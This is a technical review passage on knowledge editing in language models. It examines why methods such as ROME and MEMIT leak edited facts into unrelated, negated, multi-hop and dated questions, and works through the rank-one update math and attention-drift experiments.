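Average probabilities show that the edited answer is often likely in absolute terms, as well as likelier than the correct one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to make 1,683 false edits to GPT-J, one at a time. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, and one of its test prompts was "The color of Eiffel Tower is". On such prompts about other attributes, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4%, against 3.3% for the correct one. With sampling,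 the model would therefore begin its answer with something like "New York" about half the time. When the edited statement came before a question about a neighbouring subject, the averages were 24.9% for the edited object and 10.5% for the correct one.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and is the largest model with available rates. After ROME edits, it favoured the edited answer on about 85% of questions about other attributes of the subject, up from 16% before editing. After MEMIT edits, it did so on 65%. On the same questions, Llama3-8B reached 71% with ROME and 83% with MEMIT, so a larger model does not prevent the problem in this size range. It is unknown whether this holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

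These rates can differ depending on who runs the test. *REACT* (2025), which proposes its own editing method, also reports a separate EVOKE run on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For MEMIT, it gives an overfit rate of 78.6% on other attributes of the subject, close to the 72.9% that Ye and colleagues found. The multi-hop rates are further apart, at 24.9% and 43.4%. MEND's rate on other attributes is 62.9% in one run and 26.0% in the other, perhaps because MEND's editor has to be trained first and the two teams trained theirs differently. MEMIT's high rate on other attributes therefore seems reliable, but a single figure for MEND is weak evidence.

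### Methods that look safe

Constrained fine-tuning did well on leaks in the 2024 tests, with overfit rates on GPT-J only 3 to 9 points above the unedited model's. But the new answer beat the old one on just 45% of paraphrase questions, compared with 99% for ROME, so Zhang and colleagues call its good leak scores "less meaningful".

GRACE, which had almost no effect beyond the edited question on UniEdit, is a more extreme case. In the *REACT* tests it reproduced every edit when the question kept its original wording, but carried the edit over to only 1% of paraphrases on Llama-3.1-8B. Its overfit rates were 11.2% for other subjects, 30.8% with the edited statement in front and 6.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 10.4%, 30.9% and 6.3% for the unedited Llama in Ye and colleagues' tests.

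An edit that often fails on paraphrases can still leak into questions where the edited answer is false. On GPT-J, MEND's edits carried over to 54% of paraphrases, not much better than constrained fine-tuning, yet the edited model favoured the new answer on 66% of questions about other attributes of the subject and 47% of questions about other subjects.

### After the word "not"

A question can also keep the subject and the relation but rule out the edited answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses negation to do this. After the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should answer "English" when completing "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but not when completing "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

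Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting only completions that exactly matched the edited answer. The results for MEMIT on the Llama model were as follows for the four question sets:

| Question set | Edited answer after "is" | Edited answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
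| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

They also tested negated edits, such as teaching the model that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English. When asked about the edited fact, MEMIT-edited models gave the denied answer (here, English) in 81.5% of the CounterFact cases.

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four sets. This claim is too strong, since on Wiki-CounterFact the Llama model gave the edited answer to at most 8.2% of the negated prompts with any method. They offer no good explanation for the difference. The edits themselves worked less often on that set, but a 77.5% success rate is still far above the 6.2% rate on negated prompts.

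The high rates are hard to attribute to the edit alone, for two reasons. First, the researchers made 2,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100, before testing it, so some of the failures may reflect damage to the model. Second, their main results leave out how often an unedited model completes the negated sentence with its old answer, "French". If it often does, the model already handled "not" poorly, and the edit only replaced one wrong completion with another.

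### Multi-hop questions, completed and in chat

On multi-hop questions, an edit can raise the probability of both the correct answer and the edited answer, which is wrong there. When Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the average probability of the correct answer on these questions rose from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the model had begun to use the new fact. But the probability of the edited answer rose from 0.3% to 41.0%, and the model usually favoured it over the correct one.

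*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers edited the first fact in a chain of two, then removed the answer to that first step from the model's output and checked whether the right final answer came up instead. In the Microsoft example, this means removing "Steve Jobs" and checking whether "Reed College" comes next. They found this kind of overfitting in up to 55.8% of cases after ROME edits to GPT-J, depending on the layers edited, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model.

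If the right answer often ranks just behind the leaked one, a model that can write out its steps might reach it. In Ye and colleagues' chat experiment, the edited models answered EVOKE's multi-hop questions with the default system prompt and no instruction to reason. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply from 0 to 5 for factuality, meaning whether it reasoned correctly from the *new* fact. The researchers then rescaled the average grades to a maximum of 100.

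The ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B scored well in chat (65.8). As a text completer, however, it favoured the edited answer on 30% of these multi-hop questions and on 67% of questions about other attributes of the subject. The table gives all the chat scores.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
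| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Ye and colleagues take the rising scores down the ROME and MEMIT columns as a sign that more capable models are better at combining an edited fact with what they already know. But they tested only four models, and fine-tuning and MEND do better on the smallest model than on Llama. The main result still seems sound. The grades were reliable enough, since human raters who marked 100 of the replies gave an average of 3.17 out of 5, compared with the judge's 3.21, and the two sets of marks correlated at 0.88. Completion tests therefore understate what an edited model can do with a new fact in conversation.

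In one sample, a MEMIT edit to Qwen3.5-9B moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. Asked for the official languages of the station's country, the model correctly listed German, French, Italian and Romansh, but it also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which the edit had not specified. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a play by Federico García Lorca, from Spanish to Tamil. The model correctly named the places where Tamil is an official language, but it also called the play a "Tamil epic poem", although the edit concerned only the language. A score for reasoning from the new fact would not necessarily penalise the wrong genre.

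A third sample shows how easy some of the questions are. The edit changes an official language from English to German, and the question is which language family it belongs to. Both languages are Germanic, so the model would give the same answer even if the edit had no effect.

### What the chat test leaves unmeasured

The grading scheme has no separate score for a leak, where the model gives the edited answer to the wrong question. A reply gets 0 if it uses the old fact, rejects the new one or is empty, so the 24.2% of replies from ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B that scored 0 should mostly be reversions to the old fact. In one reply that scored 0, the MEMIT-edited version stated the new fact, retracted it and answered from the old one. A reply of "Steve Jobs" to the university question would presumably get a 2 or a 3, because it mentions the new fact without completing the reasoning.

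The judge gave 80.9% of the replies either full marks or none, and the other 19.1% partial marks. If it followed the scheme, nearly all the leaks are in the partial-marks group. Leaks would then make up at most roughly a fifth of replies to multi-hop questions in chat, and probably fewer, because that group also includes replies that went off topic.

The limit applies only to multi-hop questions, where the new fact is part of the right answer. Ye and colleagues did not test the models in chat on questions from the three tasks in which the edited fact is irrelevant, such as "When was Microsoft founded?" MEMIT's highest leak rates were on one of these tasks. No published study appears to have counted leaked answers to such questions in chat, although the questions exist and would need only light rewording.

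The result could go either way. A model that spells out its steps, as the ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B did in 81% of its correct multi-hop replies, may avoid giving a person's name when the question asks for a year. But a longer reply also gives the edited fact more places to appear. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) had edited models write whole paragraphs, and found that those edited with ROME or MEMIT strayed further from true statements than those edited with MEND or given the fact in the prompt. Scores on the usual short locality tests were barely related to the results for whole paragraphs, so the low relation leaks of ROME and MEMIT in the tables above are weak evidence that their paragraphs would be accurate.

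For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the closest measurement is in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned such models on wrong answers to questions in mathematics and logic, then tested them on every other subject area in their data. Accuracy was almost the same as before, which suggests that the edits did little general damage. But the result provides little evidence about how often the models give an edited answer to the wrong question, because the test questions shared no subject with the edits and the score recorded only whether an answer was right, not which wrong answer the model gave.

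*CRANE* (2026) documents the opposite problem in reasoning models that take images as well as text. An edited model can reject the new fact in its chain of thought because the picture contradicts it, and the usual scores miss this because they don't measure the reasoning. A leak test for these models would face the same difficulty, because a model might wrongly rely on the edited fact partway through its reasoning and still give the right answer.

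## Why does an edit change answers it was not meant to change?

After the Microsoft edit, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked what year Microsoft was founded. The model was not trained to give this answer or to avoid it, because an editing method rewards the new answer after one prompt and checks few others. The model's answers to other prompts depend on how the method changes the weights and how the rest of the network uses the changed part.

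### One prompt, many possible models

For the Microsoft edit, the main quantity that training reduces is

−log P("Steve Jobs" | "Microsoft was founded by").

The editing loss falls whenever "Steve Jobs" becomes more likely after the prompt "Microsoft is founded by", regardless of what happens to the model's answer about the founding year. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT share this objective and differ mainly in how they use it to change the model's weights. They suggest that the model learns only a link between the prompt and the answer, so it may produce "Steve Jobs" whenever "Microsoft" and "is founded by" appear.

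This hypothesis can't fully explain the leaks. Leaks after ROME edits mostly follow the subject, whereas leaks after fine-tuning follow both the subject and the relation. An objective that the two methods share cannot explain this difference.

Ye and colleagues offer a more general argument about identifiability, which means whether a set of data determines a single model. Let p be the distribution of texts that the edit supplies (here, one sentence). Training has succeeded completely when

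KL(p ‖ P_edited) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / P_edited(x)] = 0, summed over all texts x.

If the edit does not include a question z, then p(z) = 0, so that question's term is zero whatever the model answers. Infinitely many models therefore fit the edit perfectly but give different dates for Microsoft's founding. The editing method's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to reach some solutions over others, determine which of these models it produces. ROME, for example, can only produce models that differ from the original in one matrix of one layer.

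The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this argument well. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT all succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts, but their leak rates on other prompts differed widely.

Non-identifiability means that fitting the edit guarantees nothing about other questions, but it does not predict leaks on its own. The original training data also left out most possible questions, and models still answer many of them correctly. An edit starts from a model that already gives the correct founding date for Microsoft, and the solution closest to that model would keep the old answer. Explaining why the wrong answer is so often "Steve Jobs" requires looking at a particular editing method.

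### How ROME writes a fact

ROME is the easiest method to analyse because its weight change has an exact formula. Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing to choose where to make the change. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored the model's original internal states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, around layer 15 of 48, raised the average to 15.0%.

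Most of this effect came from the layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Because Meng and colleagues intervened on the states, the experiment is good evidence that these states matter for recalling a fact, but weaker evidence that the fact is stored there. Wang and colleagues note that Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits to other layers can succeed too.

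An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces the key, k, which is a list of activations for the current token. The second, W, turns the key into the value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's internal state. ROME treats W as a memory that looks up values by their keys, and makes an edit in three steps.

1. It runs short texts ending in "Microsoft" through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key k*.
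2. It searches for a value v* that would make the model complete "Microsoft was founded by" with "Steve Jobs" if the MLP produced v* at that token. No weights change during the search.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk* = v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

The third step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. ROME minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*. If the original W was the best fit without this condition, it satisfies

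WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

Adding the condition introduces a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the solution satisfies

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. This leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The condition Ŵk* = v* then fixes the multipliers:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. C, the covariance matrix, records which directions are common among keys in ordinary text. Nobody can list every key in the memory, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys of 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The estimate only has to be right up to a constant factor, which cancels.

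### How far the change reaches

Suppose that some other token produces a key k. The edit changes the layer's output for that token by

(Ŵ − W)k = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The first factor is the vector that turns the old founder into the new one, and it is the same for every token. Only the fraction depends on k. It equals 1 when k is the edited key and 0 when k is orthogonal to the edited key under the inner product defined by C⁻¹.

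In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this fraction to explain why models deteriorate after many edits. They interpret it as the overlap between two keys after a rescaling that gives less weight to directions in which keys commonly vary. In models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, the overlap between different facts was mostly close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped much more. Facts overlapped less in larger models.

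A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose keys have two dimensions instead of the thousands they have in real models. The first dimension is large for company names in general, and the second distinguishes Microsoft from other companies. Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and let k* = (2, 2). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 2), and the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5.

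Another prompt about Microsoft, with slightly different words before the name, might produce the key (2.2, 1.9). Its fraction is (0.5 × 2.2 + 2 × 1.9) / 5 = 0.98. If Amazon's key is (2, −0.4), its fraction is (0.5 × 2 − 2 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.04. Suppose the edit must change the output for k* by (−1, 3).

| Token | Key | Fraction | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft" in the edit | (2, 2) | 1 | (−1, 3) |
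| "Microsoft" in another prompt | (2.2, 1.9) | 0.98 | (−0.98, 2.94) |
| "Amazon" | (2, −0.4) | 0.04 | (−0.04, 0.12) |

Nearly the whole change reaches the other prompt about Microsoft, and almost none reaches the Amazon prompt. This matches the pattern of leaks after ROME edits. It also fits MEMIT, which lets the new value miss its target slightly. For a single edit, MEMIT's formula adds 1 to the denominator of the fraction in each edited layer. This shrinks all the changes by the same proportion, so Microsoft prompts still receive far more of the change than Amazon prompts.

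Fine-tuning does not use C to protect common directions. One step of gradient descent on W changes the output for k in proportion to the plain product k*ᵀk. In the example, Amazon would receive (2 × 2 − 2 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.40 of the change, ten times as much as with ROME. Every token of the prompt also affects the fine-tuning update, including "founded by", which a question about Amazon may share. Both effects probably contribute to fine-tuning's high leak rates on other subjects.

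*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives the general version. After one small training step on question x with answer y, the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another question x′ change by about

−η · A(x′) · S(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate, G is the error signal from the training example, and A depends on the model's current answer to x′. The middle term, S, measures how similarly the two questions depend on the weights. If they depend on quite different weights, S is close to zero and training on one barely affects the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a related analysis to offer a hypothetical explanation of why some fine-tuned models answer one question with phrases from the answer to another.

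### Why words after the subject cannot change the key

Models such as GPT-J and Llama process text from left to right, and a token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in the year" differ only after the word "Microsoft". The key at the end of "Microsoft" is therefore identical in both prompts, and so is the change that the edit makes there.

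Words before the name can affect whether the edit takes effect. In "When was Microsoft founded?", the model has already processed "When was" by the time it reaches "Microsoft". But ROME averages k* over random openings so that the edit works after many different ones, and it will usually take effect after "When was" too.

Taking the key from a later token, after the model has processed the relation, may not solve the problem. When Meng and colleagues edited at other tokens, the edits worked less well on paraphrases, changed answers about more neighbouring subjects, or both.

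Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, measured how similar the keys are in practice. They used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J, either about one subject or about two. When the subject was the same, the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often. This shows only a correlation between similar keys and failed edits, because two facts about one subject have more in common than their keys. In a second experiment, they varied whether the last edit in a sequence had the same subject as the first. The first edit did much worse when the subjects matched, so sharing a subject causes interference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the key as the reason.

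Their work concerns one edit overwriting another, whereas a leak changes a fact that nobody edited, but the same formula applies to both. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still listed interference between facts about one subject as an open problem. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes C as a main source of distortion when several edits share a subject. C protects keys that are common in ordinary text, but it can't separate two questions that produce the same key.

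Diffusion language models such as LLaDA are a useful comparison because they can use text on both sides of a word. To study how LLaDA-8B recalls facts, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, restricted which words the subject's tokens could draw on in the first layer. The first attention layer kept 84% of its effect on recall when those tokens could draw only on the relation words, but 21% when they could draw only on the subject's other tokens. So in LLaDA-8B the relation is already part of the key, and the evidence for this comes from an intervention.

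A key that depends on the relation should make leaks to other attributes less common, but an edit made with one wording may miss a paraphrase that produces a different key. Running the same edits on a left-to-right model and a diffusion model, then asking both about the founding year, would be a good test of the whole explanation.

### The new value does not specify when to use it

When two prompts share a key, an edit to one answer doesn't have to change the other. The unedited model has the same key for "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in the year", yet it can answer both. Guo and colleagues explain that left-to-right models gather many attributes at the subject's name and select the relevant one at the end of the prompt. A perfect edit would replace only the founder.

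The new value would then have to specify the relation as well as the object. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes this intended division, with the subject in the key and "founded by Steve Jobs" in the value. But the search for v* mainly tests whether the model outputs "Steve Jobs" after the editing prompt. A value that makes the name more likely after any mention of Microsoft passes that test just as well.

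Ye and colleagues describe edits that work through the subject as ambiguous. The designer intends to change only Microsoft's founder, but the edit's constraint also allows a broader rule, which is to answer "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft appears. They cite as evidence that MEMIT's unintended changes, like ROME's, occur mostly in prompts that mention the subject. The edited models behave as though they had learned something close to the broader rule, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern of answers.

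ROME does have a safeguard. Its search for v* minimises a sum of two terms:

average of −log P_z("Steve Jobs" | opening + "Microsoft was founded by") + λ · KL(P_z(· | "Microsoft is a") ‖ P(· | "Microsoft is a")).

P is the original model, and P_z is the same model with the candidate value z in place of the MLP's output at the end of "Microsoft". The second term, weighted by λ, penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Microsoft is a". Meng and colleagues added it to prevent what they call essence drift, in which an edit also changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is.

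The penalty protects only the model's predictions after that one phrase. After "Microsoft is a", the likely next words include "company" and "multinational". A value can keep all such words likely and still make "Steve Jobs" more likely after "Microsoft was founded in the year". In terms of the identifiability argument, the penalty adds one more prompt to the few that constrain the solution.

The penalty weighted by λ doesn't always preserve what the model knew about the subject. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*. The edited model then wrote that Microsoft had used it for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". GPT-J, which is larger, was better at retaining the fact that it was a game. Increasing λ doesn't fully solve the problem, because Wang and colleagues found that adjusting it trades success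 on the edit against accuracy on other questions.

### Attention drift

The edit changes the model's state at the subject's name, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. Attention heads carry information from one position to the other. Each layer has several heads, and each head assigns a weight to every token so far, which determines how much it copies from that token. Wang and colleagues studied this step in GPT-J after using ROME to edit its fifth layer. They tested questions about other attributes of the subject and questions preceded by the edited statement.

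The researchers first looked for the parts of the edited model that cause the harm. They ran the *unedited* model on questions preceded by the edited statement and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of the edited model, six layers at a time. Replacing MLP outputs reproduced up to 87% of the edited model's drop in the probability of the correct answer. Replacing attention outputs in the middle and upper layers reproduced up to 71%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two parts lie on the same path. The edited MLP alters the state at the subject's name, and attention heads then copy information from that state.

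Wang and colleagues compared the attention weights before and after editing. The more the weights at the last token had changed, the more likely the model was to give the edited answer, with a correlation of 0.62 for questions about other attributes and 0.49 for questions with the edited statement in front. The correlations were somewhat stronger for attention to the edited subject than to other tokens, and they named the shift towards the subject "attention drift". The correlations alone don't show that attention drift causes the wrong answers, since a stronger edit might increase both.

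The third experiment tested this directly. Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on each question and saved its attention weights. They then ran the edited model on the same question with the saved weights in ten consecutive layers, leaving the edited MLP as it was. The results for the two kinds of question were as follows, as relative changes in average probability:

| Question | Edited answer | Correct answer |
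|---|---|---|
| Other attribute of the subject | −89.6% | +739.2% |
| Edited statement in front | −54.0% | +28.6% |

(Wang and colleagues don't say which figures belong to which kind of question. This assignment is the only plausible one, because the correct answer averaged 10.5% with the edited statement in front, and a 739.2% rise would take it to 88%. Even from the 3.3% average for other attributes, the rise would overshoot the unedited model's 8.8%, so the patching test probably used a different sample.)

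The best causal evidence about how an edit changes other answers comes from restoring normal attention weights in models edited with ROME. This removed most of the probability of the edited answer on questions about other attributes, even though the weights that ROME had changed were still in place. When the edited statement came before the question, about half of that probability remained, but unedited models often fail in this case too.

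Attention drift is only an intermediate cause of the leak, though. ROME changes the state at the subject's name, and the attention heads respond to that state, but ROME doesn't directly change any attention weights. The patching experiment doesn't show whether restoring attention would also suppress "Steve Jobs" on questions where the name is the right answer. If it did, the edit would depend on drift, and removing the drift completely would undo the edit.

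### Edited answers are too probable

Editing methods also tend to raise the probability of the new answer much more than they need to. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) compared the average probability of edited answers with that of facts the models had learned in their original training. EMMET is a version of ROME that makes edits in batches.

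| Model | Facts from original training | EMMET edits | MEMIT edits | AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

A model can assign a fairly low probability to the answer for an ordinary fact, even one it has learned well, because a sentence can often continue correctly in several ways. A model that correctly answers which city the Space Needle is in may still continue "The Space Needle is in" with "downtown". An edit makes the new answer so probable that such alternatives become unlikely.

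An edit changes other answers because of how the search for v* works. −log P keeps falling as the probability of the new answer approaches 1, so gradient descent keeps strengthening that answer even after it is the most likely one. ROME's search takes at most 20 steps and stops early only when its total loss reaches 0.05. Even if the penalty term is zero, stopping early requires an average probability of about e^(−0.05), or 95%. A value strong enough to make the model nearly certain after the editing prompt could plausibly also dominate its answers after other prompts.

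The table shows only that edited facts are unusual. To test whether this does harm, Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the edited answer became the most likely answer in all the training contexts. The average probability of edited answers fell to between 0.14 and 0.61. After 10,000 edits, the score for neighbouring subjects was 3 to 9 points higher in five of six combinations of model and method, and about 1 point lower in the sixth. Models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit also kept their general abilities for longer.

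This intervention supports the view that over-optimised edits damage a model when there are thousands of them. It is weaker evidence about a single edit that leaks, because the tests didn't include other attributes of the edited subjects. The closest evidence on those attributes comes from Ye and colleagues, who reduced MEMIT's leaks by lowering the learning rate in the search for the new value. They argue that the usual high rate fits the edit equally well but produces vectors far larger than the model's normal ones. If they are right, the abnormal vector may be more harmful than the high probability of the edited answer.

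## What happens when the question sets a date, a premise or a story?

After a model is edited to make Donald Trump president of the United States in place of Joe Biden, the right answer to "Who was president in 2023?" is still "Joe Biden". Edited models often get such questions wrong. In the first benchmark of dated questions, GPT-J edited with ROME gave the new answer to 99.99% of questions about the current period, but the old answer to only 2.41% of questions about the earlier period. Researchers have tested dates fairly thoroughly, but have little evidence about premises and stories.

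### What a bare edit leaves out

The edited fact about the presidency has no start date, and nothing in the edit shows whether the fact holds in the real world or only in a novel.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares model editing with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. One of the twelve problems it describes is missing context. Someone who hears "The Space Needle is in London" usually knows who said it and why, and might take it as a mistake, a line from a film or news that the tower has moved. Each reading calls for different changes to the person's other beliefs. An editing method receives only the prompt and the new answer, without this context.

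A second problem is that one new fact can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but Hase and colleagues point out that it's often unclear which world that is. Some questions therefore have no right answer after an edit, however good the editing method.

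Researchers also ask whose beliefs an edit changes. Some think that a language model, having learned from texts by many authors, simulates those authors instead of having beliefs of its own. If so, an edit might change what the model writes in one voice but not in another. Later training for truthfulness may push a model towards a single view of the world, but nobody knows how far.

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) put the problem of missing context into logical form. Let K be everything the model knows before the edit E, and let B(X) be everything that follows from a set of statements X. Someone has to choose which facts in K stay true throughout the edit. They call this set the deduction anchor, A. The editing boundary, B(A ∪ E), is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. The editor removes from K every fact that the boundary contradicts, then adds E.

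Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. Before the edit, the model places Tokyo in Japan and the Eiffel Tower in France. After the edit, these two facts can't both be true. If the anchor contains the first, the tower is now in Japan, and if it contains the second, Tokyo is now in France. The second result is absurd, but nothing in the edit rules it out.

Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that two common ways of avoiding the choice both fail for edits like this one. The first leaves the anchor empty. The edit alone contradicts neither fact, so both stay in K, and together they contradict the edit. The second anchors everything the edit does not directly contradict. That puts both facts in the anchor, so the contradiction is there from the start. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the edited model would "know" everything, true or false.

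No language model behaves like that, because its knowledge is not a set of sentences closed under logic. Liu, Yu and colleagues predict that a real model will instead become less certain, since two conflicting answers can't both have a probability above one half. To test this, they put statements of the form "A is located near to B" before a question about A's country, where A and B were cities in different countries. The probability of the model's top answer fell. This supports the prediction only weakly, because the statement was in the prompt and no weights changed. It is also reasonable to be less certain of a city's country after reading that the city is near a foreign one.

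One proposed remedy is to replace the bare fact with a description of an event that would make it true. GPT-3.5 wrote such descriptions for edits from CounterFact. Llama-2-7B-chat was generally more certain of its answers to related questions when the prompt contained a description than when it contained only the bare fact.

Editing the model's weights directly barely improved its consistency with the described events. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unedited model's completions scored 0.324 for consistency with the edit. ROME raised this to 0.331, while putting the description in the prompt raised it to 0.726. To use ROME, the researchers had to split each description into separate three-part facts, which probably discarded much of what connected them. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that the model had written about the event raised the score to 0.512. The training included "I don't know"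 as the answer to questions the event left open, but the model recognised such questions poorly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.3.

Document training also supplies context. Slocum and colleagues start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the implanted fact is true.

### Dated questions

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, introduced AToKe, the benchmark used for the GPT-J figures above. They took 8,820 chains of dated facts from the database YAGO. One chain lists Obama as head of the US government from 2009 to 2017, Trump from 2017 to 2021 and Biden from 2021. For each chain, they found the latest fact that GPT-J could recall and edited in the next one. They also added an invented future fact to each chain so that the benchmark would still contain facts new to later models.

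The questions either give the years or use relative words such as "current" and "previous". The table shows percentage accuracy after one edit.

| Editing method | Current fact, with years | Current fact, relative wording | Earlier fact, with years | Earlier fact, relative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

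Yin and colleagues included the years in the editing prompts, so dating the prompt is not enough to confine an edit to that date. Most of the failures are probably leaks of the new answer, since the edited models gave it readily when the question named later years. But AToKe records only whether an answer is right, and a damaged model would fail too. The paper also has no scores for the unedited GPT-J on these questions, although the facts were selected in a way that means GPT-J could recall the earlier ones in some form.

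Yin and colleagues then tried a remedy called METO, which works with any of these editing methods. It edits both the old and the new fact into the model, each with its dates, and adds edits that make the model predict the dates. The edited models still got most questions about the past wrong. With ROME, accuracy on the earlier facts rose from 2.4% to 20.3%, and accuracy on the current ones stayed at 99.95%. With MEMIT, accuracy reached 30.3% on the earlier facts but fell to 86.4% on the current ones.

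### How a model tells dates apart

An unedited model can often answer both "Who is president?" and "Who was president in 2023?", so it must have some way of using the date. In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for it with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts. They tested 500 dated facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recall, adding noise to the subject in some runs and to the date in others.

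Changing the date hardly affected what the model retrieved at the subject's name. In layers 4 to 8, which editing methods usually modify, the hidden states at the end of the name had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between prompts with the old and the new date. Attention carries the date to the end of the prompt by a separate route, mainly in layers 5 to 15, and information about the subject arrives there at about layer 16. The upper layers then combine the two to select an answer.

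This makes it hard for ROME or MEMIT to store one answer per date. Let k_new and k_old be the keys at the subject's name under the two dates. For any weight change ΔW,

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖.

If the keys are nearly equal, the edit adds nearly the same vector in both cases, unless ΔW is very large. Words after the subject can't change its key in a left-to-right model, and this measurement suggests that a date before the subject barely changes it either.

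PRISM Edit therefore looks for a single vector that gives the right answer under either date. For the change of president, it would minimise

−log P("Trump" | later date) − 2 log P("Biden" | earlier date) − 2 log P("Trump" | no date) + penalties.

The model computes all three probabilities with the same vector in place at the end of "United States". The penalties limit the size of the change and its effect on other predictions.

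A test by Huang and colleagues on 100 facts provides the best evidence that one vector can serve both periods. They inserted the vector at the subject's name while the model was running, and the model answered all three kinds of prompt correctly for 98 of the facts. A vector optimised for the new answer alone worked with the later date and with no date, but almost always failed with the earlier one. The later layers can therefore select an answer by date, but an ordinary edit supplies a vector that produces the new answer whatever the date.

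When the researchers blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the date in layers 2 to 8, the share of facts that the edited model got right for both dates fell, as expected, from 74% to 23%. Accuracy on undated questions stayed at 76%. Blocking layers 9 to 15 changed almost nothing, even though tracing had found the strongest signal there. The model apparently moves the date information it needs to the end of the prompt in earlier layers than the tracing suggests.

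### Scores for current and earlier facts

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Huang and colleagues measured on a version of CounterFact with dates added. One of its edits makes the architect William Hardy Wilson a journalist from 2027 onward. Each method wrote 1,000 such changes into the model in batches of 100. PRISM received each change as one edit, while ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit received the old and new facts as two separate edits.

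| Model | Method | Later date | No date | Earlier date | Both dates right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
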